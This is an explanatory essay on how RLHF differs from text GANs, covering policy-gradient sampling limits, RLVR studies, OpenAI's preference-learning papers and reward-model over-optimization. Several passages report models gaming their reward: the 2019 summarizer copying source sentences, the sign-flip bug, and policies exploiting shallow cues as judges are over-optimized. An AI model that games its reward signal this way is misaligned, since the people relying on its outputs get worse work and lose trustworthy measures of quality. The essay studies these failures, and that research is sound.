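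None of the ablations removes the generator's pretraining, so they don't measure its effect. But both TextGAIL and the likelihood-trained GPT-2 did much better than earlier text GANs, so most of that improvement probably came from GPT-2 itself. Adversarial training still needed both PPO and the human texts to avoid ruining the pretrained model.

Wu and colleagues got better evidence about the effect of pretraining TextGAIL's judge by testing it on a task it had not been trained for, choosing the sensible ending of a short story from two options. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a judge that started from random weights and 70% for GPT-2 choosing the ending it assigned a higher probability. Training on real-versus-fake labels had helped the judge learn something about whether a story makes sense, but almost nothing without pretraining.

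### Prompted and unprompted tasks

Wu and colleagues also asked people to compare TextGAIL with GPT-2 trained by maximum likelihood alone. For each task, they collected five judgments on each of 100 pairs of outputs.

| Task | Prompt | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred likelihood model | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | None | 31.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| News sentences | None | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
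| CommonGEN | A few words to use | 59.6% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| ROCStories | A story that needs an ending | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

Both wins on the prompted tasks are statistically significant, but the differences on the two unprompted tasks are not. Although the five judgments on each pair are not independent, the wins are large enough that they would probably remain significant if each pair counted only once.

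The raters may have missed a real difference because people are bad at comparing unrelated sentences. Without a prompt, a rater might have to choose between a sentence about football and one about interest rates, and Wu and colleagues suspect that such choices are inconsistent. On news sentences, however, automatic measures across a range of temperatures also showed no significant gain, while the gains on prompted tasks were more consistent. The captions are harder to interpret because the automatic measures showed a clear improvement that the raters did not confirm.

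A prompt probably helps the judge for the same reason it helps the rater. When the human text and the generated text answer the same request, the difference between them depends more on quality and less on topic. The judge can also check whether a text follows the prompt. Given the words "field", "look" and "stand", the likelihood model produced one answer that left out "field": "looks at the wall and the wall stands".

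Prompts also make mode collapse less harmful, because a generator that can give only one good answer to each of a thousand prompts still produces a thousand texts. RLHF systems work almost entirely with prompts, so they would have had this advantage over SeqGAN even with the same labels.

TextGAIL's four tasks differ in more than their prompts, so this is not a controlled comparison. News sentences average 27 words and the other texts about 11, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra length made the judge's rewards worse. Length can't be the whole explanation, since raters also saw no clear difference on captions, which are as short as CommonGEN sentences. Prompts aren't strictly necessary either, since Scialom and colleagues report improvements over maximum likelihood on unprompted text as well as on question writing and summarization.

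### A policy gradient needs good samples

The generator's pretraining matters regardless of the labels or the task, because a policy gradient averages over texts that the policy has written. A good answer receives no reward until the policy happens to write it.

Suppose a prompt has one good answer with a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0. Training visits the prompt 20 times and samples eight answers each time, for a total of 160. If the policy produces the good answer once in 10 tries, about 16 of the 160 samples will be right, and there is a 57% chance of getting at least one on the first visit. If the policy produces it once in a million tries, the chance that it appears in the 160 samples is about 1 in 6,000. If it doesn't appear, every sample gets the same reward and there is no update.

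More samples would reduce the noise, but the signal would still be weak. If we treat the whole answer as a single choice and the good answer has probability p, the average reward is p, and its derivative with respect to the network's raw output for that answer is p(1 − p). This is 0.09 when p is one in 10 and about 0.000001 when p is one in a million, so even a perfectly measured gradient would be 90,000 times smaller in the second case. Maximum likelihood on a corpus that contains the good answer has a derivative of 1 − p, which is 0.9 in the first case and almost 1 in the second. Maximum likelihood therefore has the strongest effect on answers the model rarely gives, which makes it the better method early in training.

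*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a version of this argument for a simplified class of models. Its coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the best policy and its probability under the starting model. If the best policy always gives the good answer, the coefficient is 10 in the first case above and a million in the second. Any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model needs at least roughly that many samples, unless the KL penalty is strong enough to keep the best policy close to the starting model. Clever exploration can reduce the number of answers someone has to grade, but the model still has to generate at least as many as this bound requires.

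Next-word training is a good way to get coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how often a text from the training data is at least N times less probable under the model than in the data. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best, works well only if this is rare. They prove that maximum likelihood training can reduce these coverage failures faster than it reduces its own loss, and that longer texts don't worsen coverage the way they worsen the loss. The proof assumes that the data include good answers to the task. That is a fair assumption for much of what people ask of a model trained on internet text, but SeqGAN's corpus of Chinese quatrains could prepare a model only to write quatrains.

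### The machine-translation dispute

Machine translation researchers argued over the same limit before RLHF became common. They were fine-tuning translation models with policy gradients, usually using BLEU as the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) suspected that the reward contributed little to the gains.

A simulation of a single word choice used a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and starting probabilities from a real translation model. The right token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens most probable at the start earned 1, and the rest earned 0. REINFORCE made the right token the most probable one within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly moved even after a million steps. In the real model, when the top choice was wrong, the right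 token was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

Choshen and colleagues then trained a full translation system. Its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with an informative reward, and to 30.72 with a constant reward of 1 for every translation.

They attribute this to what they call the peakiness effect. Without a baseline, a constant positive reward makes every sampled token more likely. A token with a probability of 90% gets a small push upward in nine updates out of ten and a larger push downward in the tenth. The pushes cancel on average, but the random steps still tend to concentrate probability on the tokens that were already likely. The result resembles sampling at a lower temperature, which Caccia and colleagues had shown was enough to beat text GANs on quality. Part of the text GANs' apparent progress may therefore have come from the policy gradient itself, regardless of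 what the discriminator had learned.

If this were true in general, RLHF could not work, because the model would ignore what raters preferred. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested the claim in two settings. When they applied reinforcement learning to the same kind of text the model had already trained on, it gained at most about half a BLEU point. When the model had to adapt to a new kind of text, a policy gradient with informative rewards raised BLEU from 20.4 to as much as 24.9, and minimum risk training, which compares several translations of the same sentence, raised it to 27.1. A constant reward at the same learning rate made the model worse, and at a lower rate it added only 0.09.

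Subtracting a baseline accounted for almost two points of the improvement. Sampling at a higher temperature also moved more of the right tokens up from the lowest ranks.

The papers' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Choshen and colleagues had applied reinforcement learning to data that the model had already learned from, so it had little left to learn from the reward. When the reward did provide new information, the model responded to it. But Kiegeland and Kreutzer agree about the starting point, writing that all their methods would fail from random weights because a random policy never produces a translation that earns any reward.

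### How far reinforcement learning extends a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) allows a cleaner test because a program checks each answer, so a learned judge's errors can't explain the results. Researchers usually report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 hard problems it had solved, and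 found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They conclude that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce.

Later work has found much the same. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterward. It reports that the base model could solve all of them within 64 tries and was right in about one try out of four on average. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries contributed a net gain of at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. The rest of the gain came from finishing within the length limit and from being right more often. These are open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the results don't rule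 out greater gains from larger models or longer training.

There is also a good objection to using pass@k in this way. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its chance of solving it within 256 tries is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can reduce the model's variety and make it fail other problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some of them became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others, which hid the gain. Some of the new successes could be luck, since a problem that the base model solves once in a thousand tries has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 tries.

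In a further experiment they updated the model only on problems where all eight samples were wrong, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This result qualifies the sampling argument, because these updates had no success to reinforce. They made the sampled mistakes less likely, which moved probability to other answers, including some correct ones. This works only if the baseline doesn't cancel the penalty when every sample fails.

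None of these comparisons controls what the starting model had learned. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic stories. This let them vary the pretraining data while keeping the reinforcement learning the same. In one experiment, the models learned to solve problems of up to 20 steps in one kind of story but were pretrained on only two-step problems, if any, in another. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to it. At 1%, the skill transferred, even to 20-step problems.

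Difficulty mattered in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of 2 to 10 steps, and reinforcement learning didn't improve their pass@128 on problems in that range. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the models could occasionally solve, improved pass@128 on those problems and on harder ones. These experiments are the closest thing to the ablation missing from TextGAIL, although the models are small and the task is artificial. They support the view that RLHF needed pretraining, and that a little exposure to the right material can be enough.

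A model that never succeeds at a task needs something besides a reward for success to learn from. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a family of programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 tries. Training with a reward only for complete solutions did not help. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, which separated bad programs from slightly better ones, before switching back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose quickly to nearly 100%. Better examples can also help. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a model that had failed 98 hard problems solved 78 of them at least once after training on synthetic data designed around the skills they required. The human texts in TextGAIL's buffer helped in a similar way, by letting the generator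 learn from good writing it had not produced.

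## OpenAI's preference-trained models, 2019 to 2022

While TextGAIL and ColdGANs added pretrained models to the old real-versus-fake objective, OpenAI combined pretrained models with preference labels. Three OpenAI papers from 2019 to 2022 developed this combination into the standard RLHF recipe. They are the main evidence that preference labels explain why RLHF worked where text GANs had not, although each paper also changed several other things.

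### The first system and its copied summaries

Ziegler and colleagues began with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters, more than six times as many as TextGAIL's generator. Their reward model was a copy of this network with a new final layer that outputs a single score. They then trained the policy with PPO on two million sampled responses.

Their simplest tasks concerned style. The policy continued a book excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens with 24 more, and raters picked the most positive of four continuations or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive. Raters preferred a model tuned on 5,000 choices to the original 88% of the time for positive text and 86% for descriptive text. Tuning on 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. For positive text, raters also preferred the tuned model 77% of the time to a policy trained using a classifier of positive and negative product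 reviews as its reward, so this ready-made measure of sentiment was a poor substitute for their choices.

A coding error in the same project showed how closely the policy followed the reward. The error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The content of the reward clearly mattered here, whereas in the translation experiments of Choshen and colleagues a constant reward had worked as well as an informative one.

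The summarization tasks used 60,000 labels and two datasets, one of Reddit posts and one of news articles. Raters preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. The first three sentences of the source beat the trained model's summary in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

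Copying did make the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries contained only claims that the source supported. A model fine-tuned on human summaries had 8 and 19. The researchers instructed raters to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a rater can check a copied sentence quickly. The copying model had probably learned what the raters rewarded, which wasn't quite what the researchers wanted. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time but with the raters only 38% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

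The summarization system also resembled a GAN in that Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels on the current policy's output and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. Raters preferred its summaries to those from a policy trained with a frozen reward model and the same number of labels, by 64% to 36% on Reddit and 65% to 35% on news. On the style tasks, frozen and retrained reward models did equally well. These comparisons rest on very few training runs, but they suggest that freezing the reward model was not the main reason RLHF worked. Ziegler and colleagues decided to stop retraining continuously because it made the software hard to debug, and because a careless rater's labels might already be in use by the time they identified the rater.

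### Better labels and larger models

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) returned to the Reddit task and tried to get better labels. They collected comparisons in large batches and froze the reward model while each policy trained. They also trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. Before seeing the post or comparing two summaries, each rater wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. On a sample of two-way comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

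Better labels can't fully explain why the copying ended, because other things changed too. The new policies had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, and the final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. The policies also started from models already fine-tuned on human summaries, which probably reduced copying on its own. When Ziegler and colleagues tried this starting point, the resulting policy copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit, although their raters liked it less than the copying model.

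Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model reached about 70%, or 65% after correcting for length. Stiennon and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of zero, which had worked best for the supervised models. The gain therefore can't come from a lower sampling temperature, which was enough to explain the apparent progress of text GANs.

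Raters spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, while the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. If the raters had spent those hours writing careful summaries instead, supervised training might have closed some of the gap. Stiennon and colleagues considered running this baseline but didn't, because it was too expensive.

### InstructGPT

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to almost any task a customer might request. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who helped build a set of about 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers and ranked the models' responses to 33,000 prompts. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to score policies of every size, partly because training a reward model with 175 billion could be unstable.

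In the best-known result, raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so this comparison combines the effects of demonstrations and preferences. Adding a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt reduced the largest InstructGPT's win rate against it from 85% to 71%. InstructGPT also beat a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on the demonstrations about 73% of the time, which is a better test of the preference stage. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the preference labels, because InstructGPT also had more human data and more training.

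The extra training took far less computation than pretraining. Fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the model had only learned the tastes of its own raters. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted the choices of raters from their training groups 72.4% of the time, and the choices of raters from an unseen group 69.6% of the time. These results make it unlikely that InstructGPT was preferred because it had overfit to particular people, although the new contractors came from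 the same agencies as the original ones.

### A failure with the same code

OpenAI released the code for its 2019 system, and the independent researcher Gwern Branwen used it to try to improve computer-generated folk music. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes the project, which started with a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 that could already write Irish tunes in ABC notation, which represents notes as letters.

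The first attempts on music failed because of a rule in OpenAI's code. To encourage complete sentences, the code gave a score of −1 to any text without a full stop in the right place. ABC tunes rarely contain full stops, so every tune scored −1. With the reward saturated at a single value, the policy had nothing to learn from, regardless of the quality of the labels.

After removing the rule, Branwen ran about 23 rounds of training and rating between November 2019 and January 2020. Branwen listened to about ten seconds of each tune and rated 7,429 pairs, counting ties twice. The work took more than 40 hours. Many runs ended with the policy repeating one note or a short phrase, which the reward model failed to penalize. Automatically marking such tunes as losers didn't help. A stronger KL penalty made the collapse sudden instead of gradual but didn't prevent it.

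Branwen stopped the last run before the expected collapse and did a blind comparison of its tunes with the original model's. The tuned model won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%, which is within the range of chance. The two models also used different sampling settings, so a small real difference would be hard to interpret.

Branwen had more labels than the 5,000 that were enough for OpenAI's style tasks. The table shows how else the two experiments differed.

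| | OpenAI's style tasks | Branwen's folk tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the policy and the judge | 774 million each | 117 million each |
| Human labels | 5,000 choices among four texts | 7,429 choices between two tunes |
| Prompt | 32 to 64 tokens from a book | The two characters that open every tune |
| Length of output | 24 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Samples per PPO batch | 1,024 | 18 |
| Win rate against the starting model | 86% to 88% | 44% |

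Almost every difference made Branwen's task harder. One score had to guide 256 tokens instead of 24, and small batches give noisy gradients. Branwen mainly suspected that the reward model had too few ratings to learn from, especially because the paired tunes were unrelated. Two continuations of the same opening differ in fewer ways, so each rating gives the reward model more information about what made one better.

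The automatic ratings may also have led the reward model to learn more about valid notation than about good music. They made up about 18,000 of the 25,508 ratings in the final dataset, and many were for tunes with broken notation.

Branwen's experiment shows that preference labels, PPO and a KL penalty aren't enough on their own, even with a pretrained model. It doesn't show which of the problems above was decisive.

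### Recognizing the source

One argument for preference labels is that they keep the model that scores text from relying on an easy shortcut. Suppose a generator puts a space before every full stop. A discriminator that detects the space can identify every generated text, and further training then does little to teach it whether the text makes sense.

A reward model that compares two samples from the same generator can't use this shortcut. Write its score as

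r(y) = q(y) + w·s(y)

where q(y) depends on the content of the text, s(y) is 1 if the text has the odd spaces and 0 otherwise, and w is a weight the judge could learn. Both samples have the odd spaces, so w cancels in the difference r(y₁) − r(y₂). The training loss depends only on that difference, so it gives the judge no reason to change w. The judge can improve only by finding features that differ between the two texts and help to predict the rater's choice.

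The same cancellation hides real faults. If every summary from a model invents a fact, comparisons between those summaries can't train the judge to penalize invented facts. A discriminator could quickly learn to penalize them from human summaries that stick to the source.

InstructGPT's raters ranked only model outputs, but about 28,200 of the comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues, or 44%, included a human summary. Recognizing the human text in these pairs would probably have helped a judge only a little. Always choosing the human summary over one from the 13-billion-parameter supervised model would have matched the raters' preference only 57% of the time. The smaller models that supplied most of the training data may have lost to human summaries more often.

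More direct evidence comes from pairs of summaries produced by the same 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model. A reward model of the same size agreed with raters on about 70% of these pairs, and raters agreed with each other on 71%. Identifying the source could not have helped here, so the reward model must have learned something else about the summaries.

### Disagreement among raters

Preference labels may also protect against saturation, because raters disagree. Real-versus-fake labels are never wrong, so a discriminator that can separate the two sources can keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain. In TextGAIL, if the discriminator scores a human text 20 points above a generated one, the generator's reward is σ(−20), or about 0.000000002.

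A reward model that is this certain has a high average loss when raters disagree. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally difficult, each rater would choose the more popular response 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. The reward model would then minimize its average loss, at about 0.44, by scoring that response log(0.84/0.16), or about 1.7 points, above the other. With a lead of 20 points, its loss would be about 20 whenever a rater chose the other response, for an average of 3.2.

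This works only if the reward model can't memorize individual choices, and most comparisons had just one label. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs together, their reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in several pairs and so in several updates. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once.

Part of the protection comes from RLHF's use of the reward model's raw score, rather than from the labels. SeqGAN used a probability, which flattens out near 0 and 1. In the earlier example of saturation, the garbled sentences with probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁵ would have raw scores of about −23 and −35, which are easy to tell apart, though the direction of the signal could still be wrong.

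### Going beyond the reference texts

The strongest argument for preference labels is that the policy can keep improving once it writes about as well as its reference texts. A discriminator's signal disappears at that point, but a reward model can still score some texts higher than others.

Stiennon and colleagues provide good evidence that this mattered. They tested whether a summary's probability under a model trained on human summaries predicted which of two summaries raters preferred. The 6.7-billion-parameter versions of this model and the reward model agreed with raters as follows.

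| Source of both summaries | Model trained on human summaries | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion parameters | 54% | 70% |
| Preference-trained model, 6.7 billion parameters | 47% | 62% |

A model of what people usually write was close to chance, or 50%, at identifying the better summary. Likelihood and quality also diverged in InstructGPT's supervised stage. After the first pass through the demonstrations, further passes made the model worse at predicting new ones but improved its human ratings.

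In another experiment, Stiennon and colleagues changed only the scoring method. They sampled many summaries of each post from the same supervised model and kept the one that scored highest under either a reward model or ROUGE, which measures how much a summary overlaps with the human reference. Selection by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level of quality according to raters. Neither method trained the policy, so the advantage came from the reward model and not from PPO. However, ROUGE is a crude measure of resemblance, and a trained discriminator might have done better.

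The quality of the reference texts also matters. The news datasets used highlights from news sites as summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred the article's first three sentences to these highlights. Of the 20 cases they examined where this preference was especially strong, the reference omitted a key point in 13 and contained information missing from the article in 10. Producing better summaries than references like these is less impressive than writing better than careful experts.

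### Shallow cues

The cancellation argument applies only to features that both texts share. If texts differ in a superficial feature that predicts raters' choices, a reward model can learn to reward that feature, as the copied summaries of 2019 suggested.

Stiennon and colleagues looked for such cues by altering summaries. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The researchers also added "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers weren't asking for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher 66% of the time, perhaps because so many of its training posts did ask for advice.

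The larger judge made this mistake only about 26% of the time, but it was not more reliable on every test. It scored a post's title repeated twice above the title alone 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller judge. Both judges were much better at detecting serious errors, and the larger one detected 97% of the summaries that reversed people's roles.

InstructGPT may have learned to hedge because of the instructions given to its raters. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they had encouraged raters to reward expressions of uncertainty, and that the reward model learned to favor them.

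Preference labels, like real-versus-fake labels, don't guarantee that a judge trained on them will measure quality. If training optimizes the policy hard enough for a shallow cue, the score can keep rising while the text gets worse. Later deployed systems have had similar problems.

### When a real-versus-fake label measures quality

Real-versus-fake labels can also work well as labels of quality. If the human text is nearly always better than the generated text, a judge trained to prefer human text receives almost the same labels as one trained on raters' judgments. The two kinds of label diverge as the policy improves.

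| Model compared with human summaries of Reddit posts | How often raters chose the human summary |
|---|---|
| Supervised model, 13 billion parameters, 2020 | 57% |
| Preference-trained model, 1.3 billion parameters, 2020 | 39% |
| Preference-trained model, 6.7 billion parameters, 2020 | About 30% |
| Copying model, 2019 | 4% |

These percentages are also the accuracy of a label that always marks the human text as better. At 57%, the label is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, and below 50% it is wrong more often than right. A policy that beats the human references would therefore get worse, by the raters' standard, if it learned to imitate those references perfectly.

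In 2018, text GANs wrote sentences that were clearly worse than real ones, so raters would usually have preferred the text labeled real. The choice between human preferences and real-versus-fake labels therefore can't explain most of the GANs' failure. It better explains how RLHF could keep improving models that already wrote well.

The labels could still have made some difference to early text GANs, because a judge can learn to predict a correct label for the wrong reason. The odd spaces before full stops would identify the worse text every time without teaching the judge anything about meaning. This problem seems to limit a pretrained judge less, since TextGAIL's discriminator learned from such labels to recognize sensible story endings.

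Branwen proposed using this overlap to make up for the shortage of ratings. The reward model would first learn from many comparisons between real and computer-generated tunes, with the real tune always marked as the winner. Human ratings would then refine it. Branwen didn't test the idea, but researchers have since trained strong language models with real-versus-fake labels as the only reward.

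## The over-optimization experiments and the KL penalty

OpenAI's reward models learned some shallow cues along with real signs of quality. If a policy trains against such a reward model for long enough, its score can rise while its answers get worse. This is called over-optimization. Measuring it is expensive because people have to keep comparing the policy's answers as training goes on. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

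### Measuring over-optimization

The stand-in, which Gao and colleagues called the gold model, was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They sampled pairs of answers to InstructGPT's prompts and labeled the answer with the higher gold-model score as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then trained a policy with PPO against one of these smaller reward models, usually without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

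The experiments also used best-of-n sampling, in which the small reward model picks the best of n answers. This doesn't change the policy's weights, but the selected answers still have a different distribution from its ordinary output. The KL divergence between the two is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 10 for n = 60,000.

With both methods, the small judge's score kept rising while the gold score rose, leveled off and fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter judge picked "A sponge" as the best of 10 answers. As the best of 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. The gold model makes mistakes too, since it scored the judge's pick from 30,000 answers, which was about potholes, at 0.55,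 higher than the sponge.

Single prompts are noisy, but the averages follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, and R the gain in gold score. Then

best-of-n: R = d(a − c·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − c·log d)

where a and c are constants that depend on the method and the judge. Roughly, a measures how much quality the policy gains by moving and c how quickly the gain wears off. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = a/(2c), and all the gain is gone at d = a/c, which is four times the KL distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/c − 1) and the gain is gone at 7.4 times that KL distance.

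Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has less evidence behind it and can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, and found that it tracked how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers, so over-optimization is not limited to PPO.

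### What makes a judge last longer

In the reinforcement learning runs, a was almost the same for every size of judge, while c fell steadily as the judge grew. The value of d at the peak grows exponentially with a/c, so a small drop in c can move the peak a lot. By the formula, reducing c from a third of a to a quarter of a moves the peak from d = 7.4 to d = 20 and doubles the peak gold score.

More labels also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, barely better than the 0.686 from a single pass or the 0.693 of a coin toss. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Branwen's 7,429 ratings of folk tunes were above this threshold, but the threshold for his task was probably higher, because a person's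 ratings, unlike the gold model's, sometimes contradict each other.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL distance. Gao and colleagues caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

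For the gold score to fall, the judge's errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the texts the judge learned from. Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the judge's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has half the variance of the true score. Selecting answers for high judge scores then raises the true score by two thirds as much as the judge's score, so quality still improves. But if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the judge may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind cause most of the decline.

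The experiment probably understates over-optimization in one respect. It uses InstructGPT's judge, the gold model, as the ground truth, so it can't detect any of that judge's own flaws. The small judges came from the same family of models and may have shared some of those flaws.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

A short derivation shows which policy the KL penalty favors. For a single prompt, the penalized objective is

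J = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y))]

with π for the policy, ρ for the reference model and r for the reward. Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into one:

J = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

Now let Z be the sum of ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, and define

π*(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this gives J = β log Z − β KL(π, π*). Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

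For example, three possible answers might have reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the multipliers, exp(reward/β), are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which rescale to about 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. With β = 0.2, the multipliers are 1, 148 and 22,026, and the final probabilities are about 0.00, 0.03 and 0.97.

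As β approaches zero, the third answer takes all the probability. With no penalty, J is a weighted average of the rewards, which can't exceed the highest reward, so the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer unless several answers tie for first. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the judge were perfect.

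Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, a starting belief about which answers are plausible. The factor e^(r/β) is the evidence that an answer is good, and π* is the belief updated on that evidence. The smaller β is, the more heavily the judge's scores count as evidence.

They also argue that RLHF succeeds because of the penalty rather than because it maximizes reward. Their reasons are that reinforcement learning without the penalty produces degenerate text, while some methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. *SuperHF* (2023), which takes the same Bayesian view, also reports collapse in its experiments without the penalty.

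In practice, though, a small difference in reward can outweigh the prior. InstructGPT used β = 0.02. At that setting, if the reference model is a billion times less likely to write one answer than another, the two are equally likely under π* when the first answer's reward is only 0.41 points higher, because 0.02 × log(1,000,000,000) is 0.41. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 0.41 means that raters would choose that answer 60% of the time. If InstructGPT's training had reached its theoretical optimum, the penalty would have given little protection. InstructGPT worked anyway, which suggests that training ended well before reaching that optimum.

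### Penalizing or stopping early

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by running PPO with several values of β. At any given KL distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the small judge's score, but the gold score was the same for every β. A penalized policy settled at some distance, while an unpenalized one passed through that distance with the same gold score and kept going. The penalty's effect was therefore much like that of stopping the training early.

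Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits each round of updates, which slows the policy's drift even when β is zero. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts Korbak and colleagues' mathematics but agrees with Gao and colleagues that, in practice, explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training at a chosen KL distance.

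The three-answer example shows how a penalty can have the same effect as stopping early. Suppose the judge scores the third answer at 2, but its true value is −1.

| Policy | Probabilities | KL distance | Average by the judge | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| β = 2 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| β = 1 | 0.40, 0.39, 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
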